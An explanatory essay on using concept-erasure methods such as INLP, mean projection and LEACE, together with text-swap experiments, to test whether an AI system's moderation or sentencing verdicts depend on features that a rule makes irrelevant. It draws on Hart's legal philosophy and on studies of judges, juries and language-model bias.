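# Concept erasure as a test of whether an AI system's rulings depend on features the rule calls irrelevant

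## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

Concept erasure edits an AI model's internals so that simple predictors can no longer find one chosen piece of information there. Researchers use it to make classifiers fairer and to learn which information a model's decisions depend on. The second use provides a way to test how a model applies a written rule.

Suppose a platform has the rule "remove harassment". The platform includes this rule in a language model's instructions, an arrangement that *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) examines. For each post that users report, the model returns a verdict of "remove" or "keep". One reported post is borderline enough that a careful moderator could defend either verdict. Its writer has posted four mocking replies to a stranger's cooking videos in one evening, and the fourth tells her to quit before somebody makes her. The writer's profile also shows his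 religion, which must not affect the verdict under this rule.

The test deletes the writer's religion from the model's internal representation of the post, has the model decide the post again, and compares the two verdicts. The two questions are whether the deletion changes the verdict and whether it also removes something the rule needs.

A changed verdict means little until the second question is answered. To apply the rule, the model has to represent facts such as whether the post contains a threat or whether the stranger had asked the writer to stop, and these representations may overlap with that of the writer's religion. Religion can even be both relevant and irrelevant under the same policy. A hate-speech policy that *Policy-as-Prompt* quotes bars messages that encourage hatred of people because of their religion, so the target's religion matters and the writer's does not. If an edit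 removed the distinction between the two, the model would lose information it needs, and that alone might change its verdict. Here the writer's religion is the irrelevant feature, Z, and a property that the decider must weigh under the rule, such as a threat, is a relevant feature, R.

### Like cases alike

The test rests on an old precept of justice, "treat like cases alike". In the chapter *Justice and Morality* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart grants that the precept is central to the idea of justice, then shows that it settles little on its own. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so nobody can follow the precept until someone has decided which resemblances count. A court does no injustice by punishing red-haired murderers like all others, but it would if it refused to distinguish the sane from the insane. The American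 legal scholar Frederick Schauer notes in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that many thinkers have made the same criticism.

Hart holds that when someone applies a rule, rather than writes one, the rule itself determines which resemblances between cases are relevant. This makes the test feasible, because the tester needs no general theory of fairness, only a reading of the harassment rule good enough to establish that threats count and the writer's religion does not. It also means that the test doesn't assess whether the rule is just. Hart observes that officials can justly administer an unjust law, such as one that bars people from parks because of their colour, and a model could likewise pass the test by applying a bad rule with perfect consistency.

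A tester can check whether a model's verdict depends on the writer's religion, which the rule calls irrelevant, by changing the religion in the text and comparing verdicts. With concept erasure, the tester instead leaves the text unchanged and compares verdicts before and after removing information about religion from the model's internal representations.

### Open texture and borderline cases

Hart's example of a rule, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, bars vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car share some features of the motor-car and lack others, so the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers them. Hart called this property of general words open texture. He argued that careful drafting cannot remove it, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided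 what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. Rules of interpretation can reduce it but not remove it, since they too consist of general words.

In Hart's account, whoever decides a doubtful case must ask whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter. The answer is a choice, but the decider can defend it with reasons. A month of daily death threats is plainly harassment, and a single polite disagreement plainly is not. The replies to the cooking videos fall between them. In judging whether the resemblance is close enough, the decider could be influenced by something that should not affect the decision, and a reviewer would have trouble spotting this because either verdict looks reasonable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) brings Hart's account into the debate on how to make AI systems follow human intentions.

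Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher, disputed Hart's picture in the 1958 debate that Schauer (2008) revisits in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller denied that a rule's language could ever determine an outcome by itself. The test doesn't depend on which of them was right, because it requires only that some cases be more settled than others. A follower of Fuller can accept this and still hold that the rule's purpose, rather than its words, is what settles them.

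Research on juries gives some support to the idea that improper influences matter most in close cases. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, trace the idea to Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, whose study *The American Jury* proposed that close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on values outside the law. Reskin and Visher (1986), in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, interviewed 331 jurors from thirty-eight sexual assault trials in Indianapolis. The defendant's looks and employment and the victim's perceived character swayed jurors' views of guilt, but mainly in trials where the prosecution presented little hard evidence. Earlier tests of the idea had given mixed results, and this study relied on jurors' memories of what they had thought before deliberating.

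Language models show a similar but weaker pattern. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models gave yes-or-no judgements on computer code, forum comments and meals, first in a fresh conversation and then after a run of judgements on other items. The earlier judgements were irrelevant to the new item, but they still shifted the answers. The standardised effect was −0.36 on items where a model's answers had varied most across repeated fresh trials, and −0.15 on items where it had always given the same answer (negative values mean a shift towards "no"). The evidence was weakest for forum comments, the domain closest to the harassment rule. Irrelevant context can therefore affect clear cases too, even if their verdicts are harder to overturn.

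Temkit's data also show that a case can be borderline under the rule without being borderline for the model. The model gave the same answer every time on 79% of the items that Temkit had labelled ambiguous. A case is borderline in the legal sense when the rule's wording does not clearly settle it. To measure how close a case is for the model, testers can use the verdict margin, which is the model's score for "remove" minus its score for "keep", before it chooses either. When the margin is close to zero, a slight push reverses the verdict. A small shift can also change the outcome near any other cut-off. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a decision model named Jev, describes a fall in probability from 83% to 77% that changed what an application did, although automatic handling remained Jev's top-ranked answer.

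### Hidden states, directions and probes

Deleting a feature from a model requires knowing how the model represents it. A language model splits text into words and pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The lists then pass through a series of processing stages called layers, each of which revises every list using other words in the text. The list at a given layer and word position is called a hidden state, written *h*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for each possible next word, and the verdict margin is calculated from the scores for "remove" and "keep".

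Three numbers can mark a point in a room. A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the same geometry holds. A direction in that space is like "up" in the room. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used erasure method, summarizes interpretability research as showing that it is useful to describe networks as storing features along a direction or a small set of directions. If the writer's religion has such a direction, the hidden states for posts by members of one faith will tend to lie further along it than those for posts by members of another.

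Researchers find the direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with an English-French translation model. Nobody can tell from the raw numbers in the model's first layer whether the input was English or French, so the researcher feeds them to a probe, compares its guesses with the correct language, and adjusts it after each error. If the numbers held no information about the language, the errors would stay high.

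*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general form of probing. A model *f* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, and a probe *g* guesses some property *z* from the hidden state *h* at one layer. In the harassment case, *x* is the post, *y* the verdict and *z* the writer's religion. A linear probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the products and bases its guess on whether the total passes a threshold. There is one weight for each number in *h*, so the weights define a direction, *w*, in the space of hidden states.

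Projecting a hidden state off that direction takes away whatever the state has along it and leaves the rest. Imagine a lamp straight above a table and a bead hanging somewhere between them. The bead's shadow keeps its place on the table, left to right and front to back, and loses its height. Two beads on the same vertical line cast the same shadow, and a person who sees only the shadow cannot tell which bead was higher. In symbols, with *w* scaled to length one:

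*h′* = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

Here *w* · *h* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in *w* and *h*, and it measures how far *h* lies along *w*. After the subtraction, that distance is zero for every post.

### Encoding a feature and using it

An accurate probe for the writer's religion would show that the hidden states encode it, but not that the verdict depends on it. An example in which each hidden state has only two numbers is enough to show why.

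Suppose a model represents a writer's religion along the direction *w* = (0.6, 0.8). Two posts have the same words but come from writers of different faiths, and their hidden states are (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4). Their components along *w* are 1 and −1, so a probe can tell them apart without error. Projecting out *w* moves both to (0.8, −0.6). If the model computes its verdict margin as 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second, the margin is 1 for both posts, before and after the projection, so the model encodes the writer's religion but doesn't use it to reach the verdict.

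Suppose instead that the margin is the first number minus 1. The first post has a margin of 0.4 and comes down, while the second has −0.8 and stays up. After projection both have −0.2, and both stay up. The hidden states and the probe's perfect score are the same as before. Only the later step that computes the margin has changed, and the probe doesn't measure that step. Belinkov describes this difficulty in terms of training. Researchers train the model first, then separately train the probe on the states it produces, and the model's original task plays no part in that second stage.

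A model is likely to hold information that it does not use for a given verdict. A language model learns to continue all sorts of text, and knowing a writer's religion helps it continue a sermon or a letter home. It has no need to discard that information when the task is moderation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a model's hidden states as rich and redundant compared with its final output. Hidden states can also hold information that does not help with the task the model was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. A flexible probe may also be accurate because it has memorised surface patterns in its training examples,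 so many researchers prefer linear probes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in models. But they urge researchers to consider carefully what follows from the presence of that information alone.

*LEACE* argues that a model can use a feature only if its hidden states carry information about it, so removing that information must end any influence it had on the verdict. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) built a method on this reasoning, which removes a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

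Projection can change the margin without changing the verdict. Suppose a third post has a margin of 5 under the second formula and the same position along *w* as the first post. Projection lowers its margin to 4.4, the same drop of 0.6 that reversed the first post's verdict. Religion contributed equally to both decisions, but the model removes the third post either way. In a real model, the layers after the edit do more than add and multiply by fixed weights, so the tester can't calculate the effect from the direction alone, as is possible in this example. The tester has to put the edited hidden state back and run the remaining layers on it.

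## Choosing the irrelevant feature and the borderline cases

Before editing any hidden states, the tester has to choose which feature to delete and which posts the model should decide again. The feature must be one the rule makes irrelevant, and the posts must be borderline enough that the feature could change the verdict.

### Deriving irrelevance from the rule

The tester first lists what a moderator must establish to apply the rule. For "remove harassment", the list might include whether the post contains a threat, how often the writer has contacted the same person, and whether that person has asked the writer to stop. The tester then imagines changing the candidate feature while everything on the list stays the same. If a moderator applying the rule would have no reason to change the verdict, the feature is irrelevant. For example, whether the man who mocked the cooking videos is Catholic,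 Sikh or an atheist does not affect how threatening his fourth reply is.

Some features are irrelevant in every case under a rule. A judge's age, for example, has no bearing on how long a thief should spend in prison, whatever the thief stole. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists 65 features that should not affect criminal sentences, which it calls labels, with 161 possible values between them. The list was used to build JudiFair, a set of test cases from Chinese courts. Some labels describe the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex or wealth. Others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcasts the trial online.

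A defendant's occupation is irrelevant only in some cases. It should not affect the sentence for an ordinary burglary, but it can matter when the charge is accepting bribes, because an official who sells a favour abuses their office. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped bribery cases when they tested occupation. Otherwise, a model that correctly treated officials differently from other defendants would have looked biased. A tester can also solve this problem by defining the feature more narrowly. Under the hate-speech policy in the previous section, for example, the tester could delete "the writer's religion" instead of "religion", which is too broad.

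### Features whose relevance people dispute

When a rule is open-textured, careful readers may disagree about whether a feature is relevant. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, study slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and now use with pride or affection. The same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider. The policy for Meta's moderation model LlamaGuard 3 prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use does neither, which would make the writer's group membership relevant. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma expressly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so moderators could disagree about whether it allows reclaimed use or bans the word whoever writes it.

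Suppose a model's verdict on such a post changes when the tester deletes the writer's group membership. The first moderator would call this dependence a fault, and the second would call it good judgement. The test can measure how much the verdict depends on the feature, but people have to argue about what the rule means to decide whether that dependence is improper.

A series of experiments on judges raises the same problem. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied the precedent and the legally irrelevant description of the defendant, and each judge saw one of the four combinations. Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent, a weak one, had no detectable effect.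 Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. None of the judges' written reasons mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. The 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?* (2024) had shown the same pattern. Posner and Saran also tried to make the model behave more like a judge. GPT-4o dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant even when instructed to consider it, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

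If sympathy is irrelevant, GPT-4o did better than the judges. But Posner and Saran are not convinced that it did. They argue, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote, that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a human judge can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Someone who accepts this argument could look at the same results and prefer the judges.

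The finding about judges is uncertain. With 32 judges, about 16 would have seen each defendant, so a gap of 45 percentage points amounts to roughly seven judges. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, later gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

These experiments varied both a factor the decider should weigh and one the decider should ignore, and a test of a language model needs to do the same. A model that returned "keep" for every post would show no dependence on the writer's religion, but it would not be applying the harassment rule. Varying whether the post contains a threat would expose this. Holste and Spamann (2025) make the related point, in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, that studying how non-legal factors affect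 judges is no substitute for studying how law affects them, since either could account for any unexplained variation.

Reading a model's explanations can't replace an experiment either. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported that AI models had applied complicated rules about which jurisdiction's law governs a case without a mistake, while human judges had been inconsistent. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what drives its decisions. The judges who never mentioned the defendant show that the same can be true of people.

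### The text swap

The experiments on judges worked by changing the text. A tester can do the same with a language model by rewriting only the words that state the feature. This text swap is the baseline for any erasure test. It is simpler than erasure, works on models whose internals the tester cannot access, and uses the kind of text the model ordinarily receives.

Hu and colleagues built JudiFair by swapping text in 1,100 Chinese judgments. For each label, they located the sentence that states the feature, which they call the trigger sentence, or added one if the judgment did not record the feature. They then wrote a version for each value of the feature, so that the same crime might come before a primary, an intermediate or a higher people's court. The full set has 177,100 versions, 161 for each judgment. The model received each version in a separate query, so that it could not compare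 them, and was instructed to act as a judge and pass sentence under Chinese law.

To measure the effect of a label, they fitted a regression to the sentences, in months:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α · (swapped value) + (a constant for each judgment) + error

The swapped value is 1 if the text has, say, a female defendant and 0 if it has the male defendant used for comparison. The constant for each judgment, which statisticians call a case fixed effect, accounts for everything that stays the same across its versions. For example, a murder gets a longer sentence than a theft in every version, so the difference between the two crimes does not affect α. α measures the average difference between versions of the same case. Because sentence length is in logarithms, an α of −0.05 would mean sentences about 5% shorter for women.

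Anyone who tests this many labels will find some apparent effects by luck. Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each model, and at a significance threshold of 0.1 about ten of them would pass by chance. They therefore calculated how likely chance alone was to produce as many significant results as they found:

p = Σ C(N, l) τ^*l* (1 − τ)^(*N* − *l*), summed from *l* = *k* to *N*

*N* is the number of comparisons, τ is the threshold and *k* is the number of comparisons that passed it. The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when they draw on the same judgments, so the exact probabilities may be inaccurate.

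The study covered 16 models, 15 of them at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable. Of those 15, 14 showed more significant effects than chance would explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Models generally treated women more leniently when the defendant's sex had an effect, and tended to give rural defendants harsher sentences when household registration did. Both patterns match earlier research on human courts. Newer models were not significantly less biased than older ones. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the results don't show how the larger reasoning models of 2026 would behave.

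On average, swapping a label changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments (Hu and colleagues also give the figure as around 18%). This is weaker evidence of bias than the regression, which looks for changes that go consistently in one direction. The percentage also includes random changes, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature 0. Random variation can also hide bias. The models whose answers varied most had fewer significant effects, so finding no effect in such a model is weak evidence that it is fair.

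The level of the court had one of the strongest effects in JudiFair, and it shows how hard it can be to call a feature irrelevant. Higher courts typically hear more serious cases, as Hu and colleagues note, so a model may treat the court's name as a clue to the seriousness of the crime. The clue should make no difference, because the facts of the crime are the same in every version. But a reader could see the mistake as a poor inference about seriousness, which is relevant, rather than a prejudice about courts.

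Text swaps miss the influence of proxies. Suppose the writer's profile says that he is Catholic and sings in a church choir. Replacing "Catholic" with "Muslim" leaves the choir in the profile. A model that infers his religion from the choir may treat both versions alike, and the tester would wrongly conclude that religion has no influence. Similarly, the name of a college can reveal a job applicant's race even after the tester has changed every explicit mention of it.

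The swapped profile also describes an unusual person, and the model might react to that rather than to the religion. JudiFair has a milder form of this problem because some of its labels, such as sexual orientation, do not normally appear in Chinese judgments. Comparing two values of the same label helps because both versions contain the unexpected detail, but one value may still be more surprising than the other.

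Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) try to control both problems when writing the prompts for *MIRAGE*, a set of tests for anti-Muslim bias. Each prompt has Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular versions. They reject a prompt if the person's identity shows anywhere outside the words they swap, and reviewers discard versions that read unnaturally. This makes the comparisons cleaner but leaves out details, such as choirs and festivals, from which a model could infer a real user's religion. They acknowledge that some differences remain, for example in how often particular names and religions appear together in models' training text.

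Concept erasure can address some of the swap's limitations. It leaves the text unchanged, so it cannot create an unlikely profile, such as a Muslim in a church choir. It can also remove a religion that the model has inferred as well as one that the profile states, provided the model represents both in the same way. However, the swap deletes nothing from the model, so it cannot damage the model's ability to recognize whether a post contains a threat. It also shows directly which group the model treats more harshly, whereas erasure compares the model's ruling on each post with its ruling after its internal representation of that post has been edited, and the unedited model might never have produced the edited representation.

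### Finding borderline cases

The quickest way to find cases that are close for the model is to run the unedited model on many posts and keep those with verdict margins near zero. A tester who can see only the verdicts can run each post many times. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *CaseLaw* that language models may judge identical content differently under an identical prompt, particularly in borderline cases. A post that the model removes in 11 of 20 runs is close, while one that it removes in all 20 probably isn't.

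Neither method shows that a case is borderline under the rule. Temkit's models were usually consistent even on ambiguous items, and a model may also be uncertain about a case that any moderator would find easy. Disagreement among people is better evidence about the rule. IYKYK, the dataset Chance and Chang use, has 300 posts containing slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community judged each one. It keeps every answer instead of a single correct label, so a tester can find posts on which the judges split three to two. One question asked the judges to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which kept guesses about the writer's identity from adding to the disagreement. Judges can also disagree because one of them read carelessly, so a split vote is a reason to examine a post more closely but does not prove that the rule leaves it open.

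The tester can also write borderline cases. In the lending task in MIRAGE, the model should approve an applicant with a credit score of at least 700, debt payments of at most 36% of income and two years of stable work. It should refer the application for review if one criterion is marginal, and decline it if two are clearly unmet. The test applicant has a score of 688, debt payments at 39% of income and two and a half years in the current job after an earlier gap. More than one criterion is marginal, but neither figure misses by much, so the instructions support either referring the application or declining it.

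For content moderation, the case is a post about an off-hand comment at a public meeting. Several people said the comment made them uncomfortable, nobody reported a specific threat, and the post has received 12 reports. Mohammad and Sheikh adjusted these details in pilot tests until the case was borderline between "review" and "keep". The pilot version did not identify anyone's religion, so the identities they added later could not influence these adjustments.

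MIRAGE has no findings yet. Its abstract gives percentages for the bias of six models, but Mohammad and Sheikh state in their limitations section that the numerical results are placeholders. The design also has two weaknesses that a tester should avoid. One task is to summarize refugee claims, where an applicant's religion may be relevant because refugee law protects people who face persecution for their religion. The other weakness is that the main measure of bias uses the size of the difference between paired decisions and ignores its direction. If a model chose between two outcomes by tossing a coin, half of all pairs would differ even though the model was not biased. The signed difference, which Mohammad and Sheikh also report, would average about zero.

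Which cases are borderline depends on the version of the rule. Lu and colleagues assembled 50,000 posts from the social network RedNote to study hostility between men and women, and 10,000 of them received a different label after the policy changed, even though the posts themselves had not. A tester should therefore select the borderline cases again if the platform rewrites its harassment rule.

Testers also need to avoid choosing cases by the same score that will later measure the effect, because any margin depends partly on chance details of wording. Suppose that a post's margin would average 1.5 over many paraphrases but is −0.1 in the wording used. The tester selects it as a borderline case with the verdict "keep". Any edit that disturbs the model may move the margin back towards 1.5, changing the verdict to "remove". If most reported posts have positive margins, a sample of narrow "keep"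 verdicts will contain many posts like this one. Deleting religion will then seem to make the model stricter, even though deleting almost any other feature would have had the same effect.

Selecting by the margin can also make the two groups differ in ways that matter under the rule. Suppose the model adds 0.6 to the margin when the writer belongs to one faith but not another. Among posts with margins near zero, those by writers of the first faith would score about −0.6 without that addition, while those by writers of the second would score about zero. The tester therefore ends up with milder posts from the first group. Religion and severity are now correlated in the sample, so erasing religion may also damage the model's information about severity.

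The solution is to choose the cases with one measurement and assess the effect with another. The tester can calculate the first margin from a version of each post that leaves out the writer's religion and anything that suggests it, much as Mohammad and Sheikh did in their pilots, and use a different paraphrase for the test itself. Votes by human moderators could also be used to choose the cases, as long as the moderators did not see the religion. Including a group of clear cases would also help, because an edit that reverses the verdict on a month of death threats has probably damaged more than the model's information about religion.

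### What the labelled data must contain

To remove the writer's religion, an eraser needs example posts whose writers' religions the tester already knows. Before fitting it, the tester should check the following:

- Each post has labels for the irrelevant feature and for the relevant ones, and the labels do not come from the model under test.
- Writers of each faith appear among the posts with threats and among the posts without them, in similar proportions. If every threat came from writers of one faith, nobody could tell a direction for religion from a direction for threats.
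- The tester has set aside any cases in which the rule makes the feature relevant, and has written down the reading of the rule behind that choice before seeing any results.
- The posts used to fit the eraser are not the posts used to test it. A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers, which is enough for a linear probe to separate 1,100 posts perfectly even if somebody assigned the labels at random. Only new posts can show whether the eraser has found religion or an accident of the sample.
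- All versions of a post, including paraphrases and text swaps, stay on the same side of that division. Otherwise the test posts are not really new.
- Each test post has a swapped version, so that the tester can compare the effect of deleting the feature with the effect of changing it in the text.

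## How the removal methods work

The tester can use the labelled posts to look for the directions in the model's hidden states that encode the writer's religion, and then remove them. Several published methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they choose the directions. A poor choice also removes a lot of other information.

A small example shows how far the methods can differ. Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers, and that half of the posts come from writers of one faith and half from writers of another. Subtracting the average hidden state from every post, which statisticians call centring, keeps the arithmetic short. After centring, the first group's posts average (1, 0) and the second group's average (−1, 0), so the means differ by (2, 0). Across all the posts, each number has a variance of 2. Their covariance, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together,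 is 1. As a matrix, the total covariance is:

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

On average, the hidden states of posts by writers of different faiths differ only in the first number. But the second number tends to rise with the first, and the methods handle this correlation differently. For example, each method maps the centred hidden state (3, 1), from a post by a writer of the first faith, to a different point.

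### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the writer's religion from the hidden states.
2. Project every hidden state off the direction of the classifier's weights. The classifier now gives the same answer for every post, because the part of the state it relied on has gone. (The states that a classifier scores as zero form its "nullspace", hence the name.)
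3. Train a new classifier on the projected states. If it still does better than a guess based only on how common each faith is, go back to step 2.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each hold part of the information. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so *n* rounds amount to one larger projection:

*h′* = *h* − (*w*₁ · *h*) *w*₁ − … − (*wₙ* · *h*) *wₙ*

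Here *w*₁ to *wₙ* are the classifiers' directions, scaled to length one. Each round removes one direction when there are two faiths. When there are more, the classifier has a set of weights for each faith, so one round can remove several directions.

In the example, the best linear classifier uses both numbers. Among posts by writers of the same faith, a high second number usually comes with a high first number, so subtracting part of the second number from the first cancels some of the variation that has nothing to do with religion. The best weights are in the proportion 2 to −1. INLP therefore removes the direction (2, −1), although the difference between the groups lies along (1, 0). The post at (3, 1) moves to (1, 2), and the group means still differ by (0.4, 0.8). All the posts now lie on one line, in the direction (1, 2), so the second classifier can use only that direction. When INLP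 removes it too, every post lands on (0, 0), and all other information is lost along with the religion.

A real model has far more dimensions, so INLP doesn't remove them all, but it can remove many. *LEACE* reports a repeat of the Amnesic Probing experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions to hide words' parts of speech. A linear classifier could still predict the parts of speech better than by guessing. INLP is also designed to block only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

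They wanted to build a fair classifier, so after the projection they retrained the network's last layer on the edited states. A tester should skip that step because retraining would produce a different model, and the test examines how the existing model decides with the religion removed.

A feature can be unpredictable across a whole dataset but predictable in part of it. In a set of biographies, for example, a classifier might fail to tell men from women overall but succeed among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore refined their method by training each round's classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. For the harassment rule, a tester could train some rounds on posts with threats and others on posts without them. Conditional erasure takes this idea further.

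INLP often removes more than it needs to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved this for predictors that minimise squared error. INLP removes the direction of the best predictor's weights, but removing the direction in which the hidden states covary with the labels would be enough. In the example, removing (1, 0) instead of (2, −1) makes a second round unnecessary.

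They found no such formula for the classifiers that most probes use, so they proposed R-LACE, which searches for the projection through a game between two opponents. A predictor adjusts its weights to predict the religion as accurately as possible. An eraser, limited to a fixed number of directions, adjusts its projection to make the predictor's errors as large as possible. They take turns, making small adjustments. Small steps are difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE also searches among the averages. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats INLP's alternation between fitting a probe and editing the states as another way of playing the same game.

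### Mean projection

With two groups, the direction in which the hidden states covary with the labels is simply the difference between the group means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed removing that direction and nothing else. They call the method mean projection:

*w* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the mean hidden states of the two groups, and the vertical bars stand for length. The tester then projects every hidden state off *w*. In the example, *w* is (1, 0), so the method sets the first number to zero and the post at (3, 1) moves to (0, 1). Both groups now have the mean (0, 0), and the second number is unchanged. Comparing *n* groups takes *n* − 1 projections, so a tester who is comparing five faiths would remove four directions.

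Haghighatkhah and colleagues also explain why a classifier's direction can be a poor one to remove. *Null It Out* mainly used support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. When the groups separate cleanly, only the posts nearest the gap determine the boundary, however many posts lie farther away. Removing that classifier's direction can therefore leave most of the posts as separable as before, whereas a mean depends on every post.

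### Why equal means are enough

Mean projection gives every group the same mean hidden state. *LEACE* proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can predict the religion better than a constant guess.

A linear predictor here works like a linear probe, but gives each group its own score, which includes a constant. A loss function measures how bad the scores are. The theorem covers every convex loss, meaning one where the penalty on an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, which testers generally use to train probes.

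The first half of the proof assumes that the group means are equal. Replacing any linear predictor's prediction for each post with its average prediction for that post's group cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's mean, so when the means are equal, every post gets the same prediction. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear predictor.

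For the other half, assume that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. That guess gives each group a probability equal to its share of the posts, *pᵢ*. If nothing improves on it, a tiny change in the weights must leave the loss where it is, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. For group *i*, that derivative is:

*pᵢ* · (mean of all hidden states) − *pᵢ* · (mean of group *i*'s hidden states)

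This is zero only when the group's mean equals the overall mean, and the same holds for every group.

*LEACE* shows that these conditions are equivalent to two others: every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the label, and every linear score has the same average in every group. So if the verdict margin were a linear function of the edited states, its average would be the same for writers of both faiths.

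Each verdict, though, depends on which side of zero the margin falls, so two groups with the same average margin can still receive different verdicts. Suppose that after an edit, four posts by writers of one faith have margins of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four by writers of another have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the theorem applies and no linear predictor lowers the loss. But the model removes three of the first four posts and only one of the second four, and guessing the faith from the sign of the margin would be right six times out of eight. A tester should therefore compare the share of "remove" verdicts in each group as well as the average margins.

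Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count wrong guesses rather than loss, identify the same problem in mean projection: a few outliers can pull a mean away from the bulk of its group. Their second method uses the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any dividing line through it has as many posts as possible on its smaller side. The median resists outliers, but finding it in high dimensions takes so much computation that they recommend means in practice.

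The theorem also does not cover nonlinear predictors. For example, if two groups have the same mean but different spreads, a predictor that measures distance from the mean could distinguish them. Nonlinear erasers try to remove such differences. The one in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies a version of LEACE, because matching the groups' overall distributions may leave some linear information behind.

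### LEACE

Many edits make the group means equal, including replacing every hidden state with (0, 0). *LEACE* considers all edits of the form *h′* = *Ah* + *b*, where *A* is a matrix and *b* a fixed vector, and shows that such an edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when *A* maps the covariance between hidden states and labels to zero. With two groups, *A* must map the difference between the means to zero and is otherwise unconstrained. Of the edits that meet this condition, the LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the hidden states least on average.

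It has three steps. It first whitens the hidden states, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the posts vary equally in every direction and no two numbers are correlated. Next it projects off the direction that separates the groups in the whitened space. Then it undoes the whitening. The formula is:

*h′* = *h* − *W*⁺ *P* *W* (*h* − *μ*)

*μ* is the mean of all the hidden states and *W* is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of Σ. *W*⁺ reverses the whitening, and *P* picks out the part of a whitened state that covaries with the labels. If there are two groups whose means differ by *δ*, and Σ has an inverse, this becomes:

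*h′* = *h* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *δ*]

In the example, the posts vary most along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 3, and least along (1, −1), with a variance of 1. Whitening divides the part of each state along (1, 1) by √3 and leaves the rest unchanged. The post at (3, 1) moves to about (2.15, 0.15), and the mean difference becomes about (1.58, −0.42). Removing the part of the post that lies along the mean difference leaves about (0.18, 0.68). Undoing the whitening multiplies the part along (1, 1) by √3, which moves the post to (0.5, 1).

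The 0.5 comes from the best linear guess at the first number from the second alone. That guess is half the second number, because the covariance between the two is half the variance of the second. LEACE deletes the first number, as mean projection does, but puts this guess in its place. The second number has the same average in both groups, so the guess does too, and a linear predictor can't use it to tell the groups apart.

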